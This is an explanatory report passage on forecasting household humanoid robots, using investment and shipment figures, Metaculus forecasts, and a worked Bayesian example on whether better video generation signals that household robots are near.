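Investment in robots is a poor substitute for evidence that they have done chores successfully. The State of AI Report got a prediction about humanoid robots wrong because it misjudged investment, which rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. It now tracks whether customers renew their contracts and how often people have to step in to help the robots.

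Sales forecasts also disagree. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects yearly humanoid shipments to grow from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030. At a constant growth rate, about 2.4 million would ship over those five years, for all uses. Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) estimates that 3.47 million will be sold for domestic tasks alone by the end of 2030. Only 23 people contributed to that estimate, so it deserves little weight.

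### Does better video mean household robots are near?

When we use a fact from one field as evidence about another, we can state the claim exactly, name what connects the fields, and ask how we came to hear of the fact. We can also count repeated facts only once, start our estimate from a base rate, and decide in advance what would change it. The claim "better video generation means household robots are near" is a good test of this method because the connection is real but easy to exaggerate.

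The claim that household robots are near needs a definition of "near." Fortune reports that the company 1X already rents out a humanoid for household use at $499 a month, so on a loose definition household robots have arrived. A more useful claim is that by the end of 2030 a household will be able to rent or buy a robot that completes 90% of a fixed list of twenty chores, in a home it has never seen, without a remote operator.

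Some robot systems derive their actions from video models. The model predicts what the camera would see as a task succeeds, and other software works out which movements would produce that scene. A video model that has learned how a towel folds could therefore be a shared component, as in the navigating robots that benefited from ordinary video. But video doesn't record how hard a hand pushes or whether a plate is slipping. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) says the speed of progress will depend on high-quality training data and on combining large models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

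Video can also improve in ways that don't help a robot, such as sharper pictures or more convincing faces. Suppose a leap in how well generators predict moving objects has a probability of 0.4 if the robot claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, while a leap in appearance alone has a probability of 0.4 either way. A viewer who can't tell which kind of leap occurred should add the probabilities, which gives 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.33. The ratio would be 2 if the viewer knew the leap was in predicting movement, and 1 if they knew it was only in appearance.

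Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new…* comes close to the claim. It asks about a robot that can learn tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. The forecast was 45% in October 2025 and 74% in July 2026. Such a robot might learn only to wipe a table, so we assume it would have a one-in-five chance of passing the twenty-chore test. The older forecast then gives 0.45 × 0.2 = 9%, which we round to a starting estimate of 10%.

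Progress in learning from video is the first reason listed for the 74% forecast, so starting from 74% and then adding the evidence from video would count it twice. The change from 45% to 74% multiplied the odds by about 3.5. If the forecasters reacted sensibly, that increase reflects everything they learned in nine months, including falling prices and Chinese government support, so better video alone should multiply the odds by less.

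A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 1.33 gives 1.33 to 9, or about 13%. The table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Input | Lower case | Result | Higher case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 3% | 4% | 30% | 36% |
| Kind of leap | Appearance only | 10% | Predicting movement | 18% |
| Selection of clips | An unimproved generator has a 50% chance of producing one as good | 11% | The clip proves a real leap | 13% |
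| Similar leaps by three companies | Count as one | 13% | Count as three independent facts | 21% |

The starting probability matters most over these ranges. It depends on how strict the claim is and on whether we compare robots with software or with other machines, and we can't settle either question by watching video clips. The numbers are invented, and someone with strong evidence about the connection could reasonably use a higher ratio. But moving from 10% to even odds would take a ratio of 9, which is hard to defend when film-makers and advertisers would pay for better video whether or not robots could use it.

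Someone who skips these steps can be badly wrong even if every fact they cite is true. If they gave each leap a likelihood ratio of 4 and treated three companies' generators as independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by 64 and conclude that household robots had an 88% chance of arriving by 2030.

**A result that would change the estimate.** Suppose an independent tester took one robot into ten unfamiliar homes and published every attempt at the twenty chores. Suppose also that a robot has a 30% chance of passing such a test by the end of 2027 if the claim is true, and a 2% chance if it is false. A pass would raise the estimate from 13% to about 69%. If no robot passed by then, the estimate would fall only to about 10%, because even if household robots arrive by 2030, they probably won't be ready three years early.

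A training experiment could test whether better video models lead to better robots. Researchers would build two robot systems that are identical except that one uses an old video model and the other uses a new one. If both systems did the chores about equally well, the next impressive video clip should barely change our estimate of robot progress.
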